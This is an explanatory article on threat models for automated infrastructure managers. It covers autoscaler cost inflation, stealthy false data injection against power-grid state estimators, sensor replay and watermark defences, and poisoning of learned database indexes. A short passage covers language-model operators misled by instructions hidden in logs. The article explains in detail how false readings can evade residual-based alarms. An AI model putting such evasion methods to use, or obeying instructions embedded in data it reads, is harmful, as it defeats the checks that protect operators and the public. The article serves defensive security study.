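# Threat models for AI-managed infrastructure: poisoned data, manipulated optimisers and deceived automated operators

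## How automated management works and where an attacker can reach it

In automated infrastructure management, a program measures the condition of a system such as a power grid, network, database or cloud service, decides what to change and then changes it, with little human help. An automated manager is any such program, whether it follows fixed rules, applies a model learned from data or runs on a language model. It bases its decisions on telemetry, which is the measurements, logs and traces that a system reports about itself.

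An automated manager controls a system using information that comes from elsewhere. An attacker who can corrupt what it measures, learns from, optimises or reads can often steer its actions without changing its code or stealing its passwords.

### The management loop

The standard description of automated management software comes from IBM, which warned in 2001 that computing systems were becoming too complex for even skilled administrators to run. IBM proposed "autonomic computing", named after the part of the nervous system that controls heart rate and body temperature without conscious attention. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, by the IBM researchers Kephart and Chess (2003), describes an architecture in which each self-managing unit consists of a managed element, such as a server or a database, and a manager that controls it. The manager repeats four steps (monitor, analyse, plan,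 execute) and keeps a store of knowledge that all four steps use.

Kephart and Chess expected people to hand over this loop in stages. Software would first collect information for administrators, then suggest actions, and later make lower-level decisions itself. In one paragraph of their ten-page article, they also warned that attackers would turn self-management to their own advantage, and suggested that computer security might need a new subfield to prevent the "fraudulent persuasion of autonomic elements".

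A web shop that adds servers when customers crowd in shows the loop at its plainest. Kubernetes, an open-source system for running programs on clusters of machines, does this with a component called the horizontal pod autoscaler. The official documentation, Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling*, gives the rule. Every 15 seconds, by default, the autoscaler fetches the processor use of each running copy of the shop's program (monitor). It averages the readings and compares the average with a target that the owner has set (analyse). Then it works out how many copies there should be (plan):

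$$\text{desired copies} = \left\lceil \text{current copies} \times \frac{\text{current value}}{\text{target value}} \right\rceil$$

With ten copies running at 90% against a target of 60%, the ratio is 1.5, so the autoscaler calculates that it needs 15 copies. At 63% the ratio is 1.05, which is within the default tolerance of 10%, so it leaves the number unchanged. Before removing any copies, the autoscaler checks its recommendations from the past five minutes and uses the highest, so it adds capacity faster than it removes it. It then sets the new number (execute), which never exceeds the maximum in the owner's configuration. Its stored knowledge consists only of the target, the tolerance, the limits and the recent recommendations.

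The autoscaler does not check why the processors are busy, so a script loading the same page over and over raises the average just as a customer buying a ticket does. If the owner has configured several metrics, the autoscaler computes a number of copies for each and uses the largest, so an attacker can add copies by inflating only one metric. If one metric is unavailable while the others call for fewer copies, the autoscaler skips the reduction. These rules are sensible for a service that has to stay up, but they make it easier for an attacker to raise the bill than to reduce capacity.

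### Four kinds of manager

For an attacker, the useful way to sort managers is by what they depend on.

An estimator calculates the condition of a whole system from partial and noisy measurements, as the control software of a power grid does. Large computer networks need the same kind of picture. *CrossCheck* (Krentsel, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes the controller that chooses routes across a big cloud provider's wide-area network. The controller uses a matrix of how much traffic enters at each router bound for each other router, and a map of which links exist and how much they can carry. Dozens of separate services gather and combine the underlying data from routers and from computers at the edge of the network, and an error in any of these services can reach the controller.

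Other managers learn from stored data. Cloudflare, which carries web traffic for other businesses, runs a model that scores how likely it is that a bot sent each request. Every few minutes, according to Cloudflare (2025), the company sends its whole network a file listing the traits that the model considers. In poisoning, an attacker corrupts data that a manager stores and later learns from or consults. *The Adversarial Machine Learning Conundrum* (Usama, Qadir and colleagues, 2019) contrasts this with evasion, in which the attacker leaves the training data alone and disguises the input that the finished model judges.

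An optimiser keeps adjusting a system towards some goal and depends on feedback, the live signals that show how each adjustment turned out. The autoscaler is a simple optimiser. More elaborate ones steer traffic. *(Self) Driving Under the Influence* (Meier, Holterbach and colleagues, 2019) points to systems at Google and Facebook that measure passing traffic and send it along whichever path performs best.

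The newest kind of automated manager is the automated operator, which uses a language model to read logs, tickets and messages and issue commands. It depends on text, and much of what logs and tickets contain comes from outsiders.

Real systems combine these kinds. The cloud network's controller, for example, is an optimiser that takes its input from an estimator, and an attacker can target whichever is weaker.

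*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) sets out where AI fits in factories, utilities and other industrial sites. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote it with partners, making nine government agencies from seven countries in all. It covers operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitor and control physical processes. It arranges the uses of AI by the Purdue model, a commonly used division of a plant's systems into levels, from the machinery up to the office.

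| Level | What sits there | Uses of AI that the agencies list |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, actuators | Source of data for training predictive models and for spotting deviations |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable logic controllers, remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection, load balancing and keeping a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Control systems and operator screens for one process or line | Models that look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert staff |
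| 3: site-wide supervision | Production management systems, archives of plant data | Predicting maintenance needs; recommendations to human operators |
| 4 and 5: enterprise and business networks | Office and corporate systems | Language models and AI agents for business workflows; analysis of plant and office data for anomalies and threats |

Predictive models thus dominate levels 0 to 3, while language models typically stay at levels 4 and 5, perhaps working on data exported from the plant. The table mixes established uses with potential ones, so it shows where AI can be used rather than where it is in use in 2026. The distance between language models and machinery is also less reassuring than it looks. The agencies' examples for the top levels include autonomous defence of both office and plant systems, and software doing that job presumably needs some way to act on the lower levels.

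### Blue boxes, and why the old repair does not carry over

Bruce Schneier's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2024) recounts how American telephone switches in the 1960s were controlled by audible tones on the same line that carried callers' voices. Playing a 2,600-hertz tone into an AT&T pay phone could let a caller make free calls. Hobbyists built "blue boxes" that reproduced the tones the switches used, and one phone hacker, John Draper, found that a toy whistle from a cereal box made the right sound. AT&T could change the tones or try to keep them secret, but the general method worked until the 1980s, when a new standard, Signaling System 7, moved the commands to a separate channel and callers' tones no longer had any effect.

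Computer networks have the same separation. As Meier and colleagues explain, routers traditionally choose routes from messages they exchange among themselves, and the packets they forward have no influence on the choice. An attacker who wants to affect it first needs access to those messages, which few people have. However, this way of routing is slow and sometimes chooses poor routes. After a failure, routers can go on sending traffic along routes that no longer work for hundreds of seconds. Engineers therefore want networks that react to the traffic itself. Meier and colleagues attacked three such designs and showed that whoever can send or tamper with traffic can then influence the network's decisions.

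The comparison with the blue box is good, but it fails in one important respect. A blue-box tone was a command, and the telephone switch did not need to respond to voices, so the phone company could separate commands from voices without losing anything. A request to a web shop is evidence of demand rather than a command, and an autoscaler that ignored demand would be useless. The owner can protect the channel that carries the measurements, but protecting the requests being measured is harder because the public produces them.

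Automated operators bring back the original problem in a purer form, because a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text. CERT.at (2025), Austria's computer emergency response team, compares this to an actor who speaks a wedding vow on set that a colleague slipped into his script. The words are the same as in a real vow, and whether they bind him depends on something outside them. Schneier doubts that anyone can fix language models as AT&T fixed its switches, because letting data change what they do is what makes them useful. He expects piecemeal defences, but allows that a researcher may someday find a way to separate instructions and data.

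### The parts of a threat model

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can reach, what resources the attacker has, and what the model's writer assumes the attacker cannot reach. Without one, a claim that a system is secure has no definite meaning.

An attacker's goal can be narrow or broad. Usama and colleagues distinguish targeted attacks, in which the attacker needs one particular wrong answer (such as intrusive traffic labelled as normal), from non-targeted attacks, in which any wrong answer will do. The entry point is where the attacker's influence enters the loop, such as a sensor, a training file, a public web page or a log, and privilege is what the attacker can do there.

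Researchers classify attacks by how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has complete knowledge of its design, settings and data. In a black-box attack, the attacker has partial access or none, and may have to learn about the model by sending queries and observing the answers. Meier and colleagues cautiously assume that the attacker knows everything except secrets such as cryptographic keys. Caution is also practical for learned models, because Usama and colleagues note that inputs crafted to mislead one model often mislead another of quite different design, so an attacker can test such inputs on a substitute model first.

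Budget covers money, machines and time. The assumptions list what the attacker cannot do. They deserve the closest reading because the defender's proofs and tests do not cover an attack that violates one of them.

An attacker's privilege needs a finer scale than "inside" and "outside". Meier and colleagues use three levels: control of a host, control of a link, and control of the network. A service open to the public needs two lower levels as well, making five in total.

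1. An outsider uses a public interface as anyone may, by loading pages or submitting forms.
2. A paying participant has an account or a contract, and with it the right to consume resources, file tickets or report results that the manager takes into account.
3. The holder of a compromised device controls a machine inside the system and can alter or invent whatever that machine sends.
4. An interceptor on a link can record, change, drop, delay and inject traffic there, but cannot break encryption.
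5. An insider with operator rights can do all this anywhere and can change the configuration as well. A successful phishing message to an honest operator may be enough to get here.

A higher level of access does not always include every capability of the levels below it. An interceptor facing an encrypted link can delay a reading but cannot rewrite it, whereas a compromised sensor can send a false reading under its own valid key. Changing the algorithm, however, takes operator rights, and attackers at lower levels can change only the state on which the algorithm works. Meier and colleagues draw this distinction for networks. Most of the attacks that matter for automated managers require changing only the state.

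Suppose a ticket shop runs on the autoscaler described above. On an ordinary day it needs ten copies at the 60% target, and the owner has set a maximum of 40 copies.

| Part | Entry for the ticket shop |
|---|---|
| Goal | Make the owner pay for servers that customers do not need |
| Entry point | The public search page, where every request costs processor time |
| Privilege | Outsider (rung 1) |
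| Knowledge | The scaling rule, target, tolerance and maximum; no passwords or keys |
| Budget | Enough machines to cause as much processor work as all real customers together, for several hours |
| Assumptions | Processor readings are accurate; the autoscaler's code and settings are intact; the attacker cannot raise the maximum |

Under this rule, doubling the work doubles the number of copies, from ten to 20. To reach the maximum, an attacker would have to add three times the customers' own load. The bill would then stop rising at four times its usual level, but any further load would slow the shop for everybody. Encrypting the processor readings would not help, because the readings are all accurate.

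The attack is harder with a different entry under "privilege". Suppose the attacker controls only the machine that reports for one of the ten copies, and the other nine report 60%. That machine would have to report more than 120% to pull the average past the tolerance. A reading can exceed 100% because it is a percentage of the processor time the copy requested, but one this high would stand out. An interceptor who could rewrite all ten readings would need only 67% in each, and no single reading would look odd.

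### Attacks, faults and drift

False input also occurs without an attacker. A fault is an unintended error in a sensor, program or configuration. Drift is a slower process in which a model loses accuracy because conditions no longer match its training data. CISA and its partners give changes to a production process as one cause. In an attack, someone chooses the input for its effect.

It is hard to tell an attack from an internal fault by the symptoms. On 18 November 2025 much of Cloudflare's network began returning errors, recovered, and failed again. The company's engineers suspected a very large denial-of-service attack, partly because Cloudflare's status page, which is hosted elsewhere, happened to go down at the same time. The actual cause was a change to database permissions, which made a query return duplicate rows and doubled the size of the file that feeds the bot-scoring model.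 The query ran every five minutes on a database cluster that was only partly updated, so it could produce either a good file or a bad one, and the network recovered or failed accordingly. On one version of Cloudflare's software the oversized file caused a crash. On the older version every request received a bot score of zero, so customers' rules for blocking bots, working as written, shut out real visitors. Cloudflare has since promised to check its own configuration files as strictly as it checks input from users.

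Krentsel and colleagues reconstruct an outage that began when an update to the services that gather link data from routers introduced a timing bug. Some of these services passed on their regional maps before all the routers had answered, so the combined map lacked roughly a third of the network's real capacity. It still passed the controller's checks, which tested only whether the map or any region in it was empty. The controller then computed the best possible routes for the incomplete map, which led to throttled traffic and congestion on the real network. Wrong inputs to the controller were the most common root cause of major outages in that network between 2019 and 2024, accounting for more than a third of them.

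These cases are good evidence that false input alone can bring down a large system, but weaker evidence of how well a defence would hold against an adversary. The incomplete map passed the checks by accident, whereas an attacker who knew the checks would design input to pass them and choose when to send it. Operators who tune their checks on past incidents are preparing for errors that do not change in response to those checks.

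In most attacks on automated managers, as in the map outage, the manager behaves correctly on false input. The controller's route calculation had no defect for testing to find. The ticket shop is a slight variation, in which the readings were accurate but the inference drawn from them, that busy processors mean customers, was false. Correct behaviour is harder to define for automated operators. Anyone can check the autoscaler's output against its formula, but no comparable rule settles which sentences in a log a language model should treat as facts and which, if any, as orders.

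## False measurements that pass consistency checks

Meter readings from a power grid are easier to check than sentences in a log, because physics relates the readings to one another. Power that flows into a junction has to flow out, so a broken meter's readings are usually inconsistent with those of nearby meters. Grid control centres have long used these inconsistencies to find bad readings. But an attacker who controls several meters can change their readings together so that they remain consistent.

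### State estimation and its alarm

A grid's estimator performs what power engineers call state estimation, which usually means calculating the voltage angle at each bus (a point where lines meet, such as a substation). The voltage at a bus rises and falls in a wave, and the angle is how far that wave runs ahead of the wave at a chosen reference bus. Power flows from buses that are ahead to buses that are behind. Control centre staff use the estimate to work out what would happen if a line or generator failed, and adjust the grid accordingly.

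Engineers often approximate the physics with a linear model, the "DC" model:

$$z = Hx + e$$

Here $z$ is the list of $m$ meter readings, $x$ the list of $n$ unknowns and $e$ the meters' errors. The matrix $H$ gives the effect of each unknown on each reading, and it depends on which lines connect which buses and on the lines' electrical properties. Since there are more meters than unknowns, noisy readings rarely fit any $x$ exactly. The estimator therefore chooses the $\hat{x}$ that minimises the sum of the squared differences between $z$ and $Hx$. If all the meters are equally accurate, the answer is

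$$\hat{x} = (H^{T}H)^{-1}H^{T}z$$

The residual, $r = z - H\hat{x}$, is the part of the measurements that the estimated state does not explain. The software raises an alarm when the residual's length, $\lVert r \rVert$, exceeds a threshold. Engineers derive the threshold from the meters' normal errors, for example so that untampered readings cause a false alarm 5% of the time.

Consider three buses joined in a triangle by identical lines. One is the reference bus, and the other two have angles $x_1$ and $x_2$. In suitable units, the meters on the three lines read $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$. With true angles of 0.10 and 0.04, they read 0.10, 0.04 and 0.06. The first reading should equal the sum of the other two, and this is the only check that the grid provides. The general formulas reduce to

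$$\hat{x}_1 = \frac{2z_1 + z_2 + z_3}{3}, \qquad \hat{x}_2 = \frac{z_1 + 2z_2 - z_3}{3}, \qquad \lVert r \rVert = \frac{|z_1 - z_2 - z_3|}{\sqrt{3}}$$

| Case | Readings | Estimate of $x_1$ | Estimate of $x_2$ | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest meters | 0.10, 0.04, 0.06 | 0.100 | 0.040 | 0 |
| First reading raised by 0.05 | 0.15, 0.04, 0.06 | 0.133 | 0.057 | 0.029 |
| First and third raised by 0.05 | 0.15, 0.04, 0.11 | 0.150 | 0.040 | 0 |

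If the meters' errors have a standard deviation of 0.005, the 5% threshold is about 0.01, so a residual of 0.029 sets off the alarm. The operators cannot tell which meter is wrong, because the discrepancy is the same size, 0.017, at all three. Raising the third reading as well silences the alarm and increases the error in $x_1$ from 0.033 to 0.05. If the line between bus 1 and the reference bus can carry at most 0.12, the control centre now sees an overload that does not exist and may cut generation to relieve it.

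### Why the residual does not change

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that the same trick works on any grid under the linear model. Suppose the attacker wants to shift the estimate by $c$, which can be any list of $n$ numbers, and adds $a = Hc$ to the readings. The new estimate is

$$(H^{T}H)^{-1}H^{T}(z + Hc) = \hat{x} + c$$

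and the new residual is

$$(z + Hc) - H(\hat{x} + c) = z - H\hat{x}$$

which is the old residual. In the triangle, $c = (0.05, 0)$ gives $a = (0.05, 0, 0.05)$, the change in the table's last row.

The uncompromised meters' errors remain in the residual unchanged, so a stricter threshold does not help, however large or small $c$ is. Power engineers already had methods for finding several related bad readings at once, but those methods also relied on the residual to detect a problem. The false readings are exactly what the meters would report if the grid were in a different condition, so a consistency test cannot distinguish that condition from the real one.

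### How many meters the attacker needs

Liu and colleagues simulated the attack on five standard test grids with between 9 and 300 buses. An attacker who could choose which meters to compromise, and who didn't need to produce a specific error in the estimate, needed four meters in every grid, including the largest, which has 1,122. The number is small because each bus connects to only a few others, so most entries of $H$ are zero and a change in one unknown affects few readings. Ten meters were usually enough to falsify one particular unknown. Falsifying ten unknowns at once in the 300-bus grid took between 55 and 140 meters.

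An attacker who cannot choose which meters to corrupt needs far more of them than one who has studied the grid and can pick targets. When meters were picked at random, a reasonable chance of success generally required corrupting 30 to 70% of them. At 30%, the chance of finding an undetectable change was about 0.6 in the 300-bus grid but only 0.1 in the 118-bus grid. Liu and colleagues also proved that corrupting any $m - n + 1$ meters is always enough, which means two of the three meters in the triangle and 824 of the 1,122 in the largest grid.

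These results assume that the attacker knows all of $H$. In a longer article under the same title, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) explain why this and other conditions are hard to meet. Maintenance and unexpected outages often change a grid's layout, and normally only the control centre has the current version. Many meters are inside guarded substations, and experienced operators may notice that something is wrong. The linear model is also inaccurate on large grids, which may limit the attack's effect. Later research has weakened the objections about knowledge and linearity, but it mostly assumes that the attacker has access to the meters.

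### Attackers with partial knowledge

An attacker may need much less than the whole of $H$. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) proved in *From Cycle Space to Cycle Manifold* that, in the linear model with a meter on every line, the residual test checks only the constraints around the grid's loops, such as $z_1 = z_2 + z_3$ in the triangle. Knowing these constraints is necessary and sufficient for constructing every undetectable change. The attacker has to know which lines form loops and the ratios between the properties of lines in connected loops, but not the absolute values of those properties. The properties of lines that belong to no loop are irrelevant.

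An attacker can learn these constraints from past readings, because untampered readings obey them. Li and colleagues used only recorded line flows from a simulation of the 118-bus test grid, which has 186 lines and 69 independent loops. The constraints they recovered overlapped the true set by more than 99% at noise levels up to about 6%, and by about 91% at 10% noise. Four older methods reached 84.5 to 87.3% at 10% noise.

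The result also limits a proposed defence in which the operator deliberately changes the electrical properties of lines to make an attacker's knowledge out of date. The defence works only if the changes alter the loop constraints. Scaling these properties by the same factor for every line in a group of connected loops changes $H$ but not the constraints. Li and colleagues suggest that operators could instead withhold or protect selected line readings, so that someone who steals the records cannot reconstruct the loops.

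### Nonlinear estimators and learned detectors

Real power flows are not linear in the angles. In the fuller "AC" model, readings follow $z = h(x) + e$, where $h$ is a nonlinear function that also covers voltage magnitudes. This makes the attacker's calculations harder. The triangle example shows why if its meters read the sines of the same angles, which is closer to how lines behave. At the original angles of 0.10 and 0.04, a false increase of 0.05 in $x_1$ still requires adding almost exactly 0.05 to the first and third readings. At angles of 1.0 and 0.4, it requires adding 0.026 to the first and 0.041 to the third. The attacker therefore has to know the current state as well as the grid. *Cycle-Space Informed Detection of Autoencoded Blind False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) makes the general point that the attacker must recalculate the sensitivities at each operating point, whereas $H$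 in the linear model is constant.

The weakness itself remains. Xiao and Weng (2026) describe it geometrically in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*. The sets of readings that obey the physics form a curved surface in the space of all possible readings, and the residual measures how far a given set is from that surface. A false set that lies on the surface has a residual of zero, so a residual check cannot detect it.

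Xiao and Weng tested whether an attacker without a model of the particular grid could produce false readings consistent with its physics. They trained a neural network on past readings, building in the general form of the power-flow equations but not the grid's layout or line properties. They simulated grids of 14 to 200 buses, with demand patterns from a Pittsburgh utility and 2% meter noise. With the alarm threshold set to pass 95% of genuine readings, 95.1% of the false ones also passed. The alarm would therefore not help an operator tell false readings from genuine ones.

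Larger falsifications were slightly easier to detect. At three times the original strength, 92.4% passed, so an operator would see about 76 alarms per thousand sets of readings instead of the usual 50. That difference would become noticeable over a long enough period.

A learned detector did no better. It was trained on normal readings and raised an alarm when it could not accurately reproduce a new set. At the original strength, it missed 96.9% of the false readings, more than the conventional test missed. Xiao and Weng attribute this to the fact that the learned detector made no explicit use of the physical model.

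The attacker still needs enough data and control of enough meters. The pass rate fell as Xiao and Weng cut the history from 1,440 sets of readings to 144, and on the 14-bus grid it dropped sharply when the attacker controlled too few meters. Li and colleagues consider learning the nonlinear loop constraints from measurements alone an open problem, and their own nonlinear method requires information about which lines connect which buses. The two findings are compatible because Xiao and Weng's network only had to come close enough to the surface to pass the test, while Li and colleagues want the complete set of undetectable changes.

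*Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) takes another approach, treating missing noise as a sign that a neural network generated the readings. This sign may not stay reliable for long against an attacker who knows about it. The attack model in *Cycle-Space Informed Detection* already adds random noise, and the original $a = Hc$ attack leaves the meters' real noise in place.

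### Protecting enough meters

Protecting enough meters from tampering prevents the attack. If the attacker cannot alter a meter, that meter's entry in $a$ must be zero, which puts one condition on $c$. With enough such conditions, the only possible $c$ is zero.

In the triangle, protecting one meter is not enough. Each of the following changes shifts the estimate and leaves no residual:

- With the first meter protected, the attacker raises the second by 0.05 and lowers the third by 0.05.
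- With the second protected, the attacker raises the first and third by 0.05, as before.
- With the third protected, the attacker raises the first and second by 0.05.

Protecting any two meters is enough to make tampering with the third detectable. The two protected readings determine both angles, so a change to the third breaks the one constraint that the three share. That change may still distort the estimate somewhat, as in the table's second row.

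*Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation*, by Bobba and colleagues (2010), gives the general result for the linear model, which is that protecting a set of "basic measurements" is necessary and sufficient to detect these attacks. This is a smallest set of measurements that determines the whole state, so it has as many meters as there are unknowns. If fewer meters were protected, some non-zero $c$ would change none of their readings. Bobba and colleagues also consider having the operator verify some of the unknowns independently.

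Protecting a basic set of meters blocks every attack of the form $a = Hc$, but the 300-bus grid has 299 unknowns, so the operator would have to protect at least 299 of its 1,122 meters. None of those 299 can be redundant, because two meters that measure the same thing count as one. Each protected reading must also be true when it leaves the meter, which encryption alone does not ensure. Protecting only part of a basic set still rules out some attacks and forces the attacker to compromise more meters for others.

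### Replaying old readings

Operators can also compare readings with earlier ones. *Survey and New Directions for Physics-Based Attack Detection in Control Systems* describes monitors that model how an industrial plant's readings develop over time and flag departures from the pattern. Such a monitor would probably detect a sudden jump of 0.05 in the triangle, though a slow drift might stay under its threshold. An attacker can also evade it through replay, by recording readings while the plant is running normally and later substituting them for the live ones.

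Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. While it changed how the centrifuges ran, it fed recorded normal readings to the monitoring systems, so the plant looked normal to its operators.

An attacker who replays old readings does not need to know the plant's physics. *A practical physical watermarking approach to detect replay attacks* (Ahmed et al., 2022) explains that the old readings are statistically identical to the true ones when the plant is in a steady state. They also pass the residual test, because they were consistent when the meters took them. However, the attacker has to replace all three readings if the triangle's condition has changed since the recording, because one old reading will normally disagree with two live ones. Protecting two meters therefore helps here too. A signed timestamp stops an attacker on the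 link from presenting old readings as new, but a compromised controller can put a fresh timestamp on any reading.

The control engineers Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed a way to detect recordings played back in place of live sensor readings. The controller adds a small, secret, random signal, called a physical watermark, to its commands and checks that the readings respond. For example, if a heater gets slightly more power than usual, the temperature should rise slightly. A recording should fail this check because it contains the response to an earlier random signal, unrelated to the current one.

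Suppose that at each step the controller nudges its command up or down at random, enough to move the next reading by 0.1, while ordinary noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. A single reading is almost useless. The detector therefore takes the difference between each reading and the value expected without the nudge, counts it as positive if it goes in the direction of the nudge and negative otherwise, and averages over many steps. With live readings the average is close to 0.1, and with replayed ones it is close to zero. The random error in an average of $N$ readings is about $0.5/\sqrt{N}$, so separating the two cases by three standard errors takes

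$$N \approx \left(\frac{3 \times 0.5}{0.1}\right)^2 = 225 \text{ readings}$$

Each nudge also moves the plant away from where the controller wants it. Halving the size of the nudges cuts this added disturbance, measured as variance, to a quarter, but the detector then needs 900 readings. The operator has to choose between steadier operation and faster detection of a replay.

Designers have treated this choice as an optimisation problem. *Sequential Detection of Deception Attacks in Networked Control Systems with Watermarking* (2018) describes an earlier design that maximises the difference between the residuals with and without an attack, subject to a cap on the extra control cost. In *An On-line Design of Physical Watermarks*, Liu, Yan and colleagues also seek the best trade-off, and extend the method to systems with unknown parameters.

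The watermark has to stay secret while the controller is using it. *Detecting integrity attacks on control systems* considers an attacker who knows the system and can read some of the commands and sensor signals in real time. Such an attacker can calculate the readings that the watermark should produce and send those in place of the real ones, so the paper proposes a more robust watermark and detector. *Revisiting a Watermark Based Detection Scheme to Handle Cyber Physical Attacks* re-examines the original detector against a new kind of attacker, proposes several watermarks in response, and tests them in numerical simulations.

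A watermark would also miss some false data that involve no replay. If an attacker adds a constant to live readings, for example, the readings still respond to the secret signal. Watermarks and protected meters cover different attacks, so an operator worried about both kinds of attack needs both defences.

### Evidence outside simulation

Almost all the measured results for power grids come from simulations on standard test grids, in which researchers assume the attacker controls the meters. These simulations are good evidence of what a residual test can detect, but much weaker evidence of how often anyone could corrupt the right meters in guarded substations or how staff would respond to an odd estimate.

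Some researchers have gone beyond simulation. *Secure Control Systems* (Teixeira, Sou and colleagues, 2015) mentions earlier work that evaluated attack scenarios on a real benchmark system. A workshop presentation on stealth attacks against power systems (Sandberg, Dán and colleagues, 2011) included an experimental validation of a "security index", which measures how hard it is to falsify a particular reading without causing an alarm. There appears to be no public record of an attacker using $a = Hc$ on a working grid.

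Real intrusions are better evidence that attackers can gain access to equipment. Xiao and Weng cite Stuxnet and Triton as signs that attacks on infrastructure are feasible. Triton was malware that attacked the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia in 2017. Neither attack targeted a grid's state estimator, but Stuxnet does show that an attacker can reach controllers in a closely guarded plant and deceive its operators just by replaying recorded readings.

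On 14 August 2003, an accidental blackout hit about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. It is the clearest example of the harm that can follow when a control centre loses track of the grid's state. Sandberg and colleagues point out that a software bug had stalled alarms in the energy management system for more than an hour.

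## Poisoned data in managers that learn or remember

Poisoned data can keep misleading a manager that learns or remembers long after the attacker has left, whereas a false meter reading misleads a grid's estimator only while the attacker keeps sending it. Databases are a good example, because some of their components now learn from the records they hold or the queries they answer, and ordinary users supply both.

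### What a learned index predicts

A database uses an index to find a record from its key, such as an order number. The usual design, the B-tree, is a branching structure that the software follows down to the record. Its speed depends on the number of keys but hardly at all on their values. In 2018 Tim Kraska and colleagues proposed a learned index, in which a model predicts where the record is.

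The records sit in memory in the order of their keys, so a key's position is its rank. The model has to learn the keys' cumulative distribution, which gives, for any value, the number of keys that are no larger. The simplest model is a straight line:

$$\text{predicted rank} = wk + b$$

Here $k$ is the key, and the software picks $w$ and $b$ to minimise the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between predicted and true ranks. Storing $w$ and $b$ takes far less memory than storing a tree. If the prediction is wrong, the software searches the neighbouring positions until it finds the key, so a larger error means a slower lookup.

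Suppose a table has four records with the keys 10, 20, 30 and 40. Their ranks are 1 to 4, so a straight line maps each key exactly to its rank. Then a user adds records with the keys 11 and 12.

| Key | Rank before | Rank after | New best line's prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1.98 | +0.98 |
| 11 (new) | – | 2 | 2.13 | +0.13 |
| 12 (new) | – | 3 | 2.27 | −0.73 |
| 20 | 2 | 4 | 3.43 | −0.57 |
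| 30 | 3 | 5 | 4.87 | −0.13 |
| 40 | 4 | 6 | 6.32 | +0.32 |

Sato, Aumüller and Matsui (2026), in *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions*, give the error of the best possible line in terms of the variances of the keys and ranks and their covariance:

$$\text{MSE} = \mathrm{Var}(r) - \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(k,r)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(k)} = 2.917 - \frac{17.917^2}{123.917} \approx 0.33$$

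Before the insertions, the error was 0. In ordinary line-fitting, a new point leaves the other points where they were. Here the two new keys pushed 20, 30 and 40 up two places each, so the line has to fit three moved points as well as two new ones. Placing the new keys at 15 and 25 instead would have raised the error to only 0.06, because that bends the curve less than a cluster at one end does.

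### Poisoning before the build

*The Price of Tailoring the Index to Your Data* (Kornaropoulos, Ren and Tamassia, 2020) was the first study of this attack. The attacker knows all the legitimate keys and can add up to 20% more before the database builds its index. The added keys must lie between the smallest and largest legitimate keys, since keys outside that range would be easy to spot. The attacker adds one key at a time, always choosing the one that raises the error most.

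Kornaropoulos and colleagues believed that the best place for a single poisoned key was always next to an existing key, and Sato and colleagues have since proved it. Adding keys one at a time, each in the best place, comes close to the best overall attack but does not always match it. Sato and colleagues calculated an upper limit on the error that any attack could cause, and in 3,000 trials this limit averaged only 1.03 times the error from the step-by-step attack.

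On a single line, the attack raised the mean squared error by up to 100 times. Kornaropoulos and colleagues also attacked a two-stage design, in which a neural network directs each query to one of many lines, each covering a small range of keys. On simulated data, the error of the whole index rose by up to 300 times and that of individual lines by up to 3,000 times. The effects were smaller on real data. With 5,300 distinct salaries of Miami-Dade County employees as keys, the error of the whole index rose by 4 to 24 times. With 10% poisoning, the average distance between predicted and true positions tripled.

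These ratios make the attack look worse than it is for users. When squared error rises a hundredfold, distance rises only about tenfold, and software that doubles its search range at each step needs just three or four more doublings to cover that. Kornaropoulos and colleagues did not measure lookup times, because the fast code behind the original learned index was not public. Sato and colleagues measured them for a single line fitted to 1,000 keys. With 20% poison, lookups took up to 1.6 times as long, while adding the same number of random keys made almost no difference.

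Some learned indexes limit their prediction error, so poisoning makes them larger instead of less accurate. The PGM-index, which the search engine Manticore uses for some of its indexes, fits the curve with as few straight segments as possible while keeping every prediction within a set distance of the true rank. In *Poisoning Attacks on the PGM-index*, Sato, Aumüller and Matsui (2026) add keys that force it to use more segments. With 10% poison, the index grew 120-fold on one dataset and 1.5- to 6.7-fold on five others. Random keys doubled its size on the first dataset and enlarged it by at most 2% on the others. Lookups slowed by at most 22%.

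The index that grew 120-fold was exceptionally small to begin with. The attack enlarged it from about 0.01 to 1.2 megabytes, still far less than the 15.6 megabytes that a B+-tree, a common form of B-tree, needed for the same keys. An operator can reduce the potential for such growth by setting a tighter error limit, but the index then uses more memory before any attack because each segment covers fewer keys. On the same dataset, a limit of 16 positions instead of 128 would have held the increase in segments to 11.6-fold.

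### Poisoning while the index is running

ALEX is a learned index for data that keep changing. It leaves gaps between records for new keys, and enlarges or splits parts of the index that get too full. Jue (2026), in *Poisoning Learned Index Structures*, compared two attacks on it, each adding up to 20% more keys. In the static attack, the poison was already among the keys when ALEX built its index. Lookups then took at most 1.03 times as long as on clean data, and the results varied so irregularly that Jue attributed most of the variation to noise. In the run-time attack, keys arrived in batches, and Jue timed lookups of the original keys after each batch. These lookups took up to 2.8 times as long at the peak and often stayed slow.

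According to Jue, ALEX's ability to adapt absorbs static poison but gives a run-time attacker something to exploit. An index that starts with awkward keys can divide them among several models and leave room where it is needed. In the run-time attack, each batch of keys fills gaps and triggers more enlarging and splitting, so the attacker's keys determine how the index reorganises itself. The damage comes more from the accumulated structural changes than from a badly fitted line.

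The run-time half of this explanation has better support. Jue did not test ALEX with its adaptation switched off, and the static tests used at most 100,000 keys, compared with up to a million in the run-time tests. Random keys often did as much damage by the end as keys chosen with full knowledge of the index's structure. That makes the attack easy, but also suggests that ordinary growth in an unusual pattern could slow ALEX without any attacker. The slowdown depended on where the keys landed, and was smallest on data from Facebook, where most of them fell into a narrow part of the sorted order.

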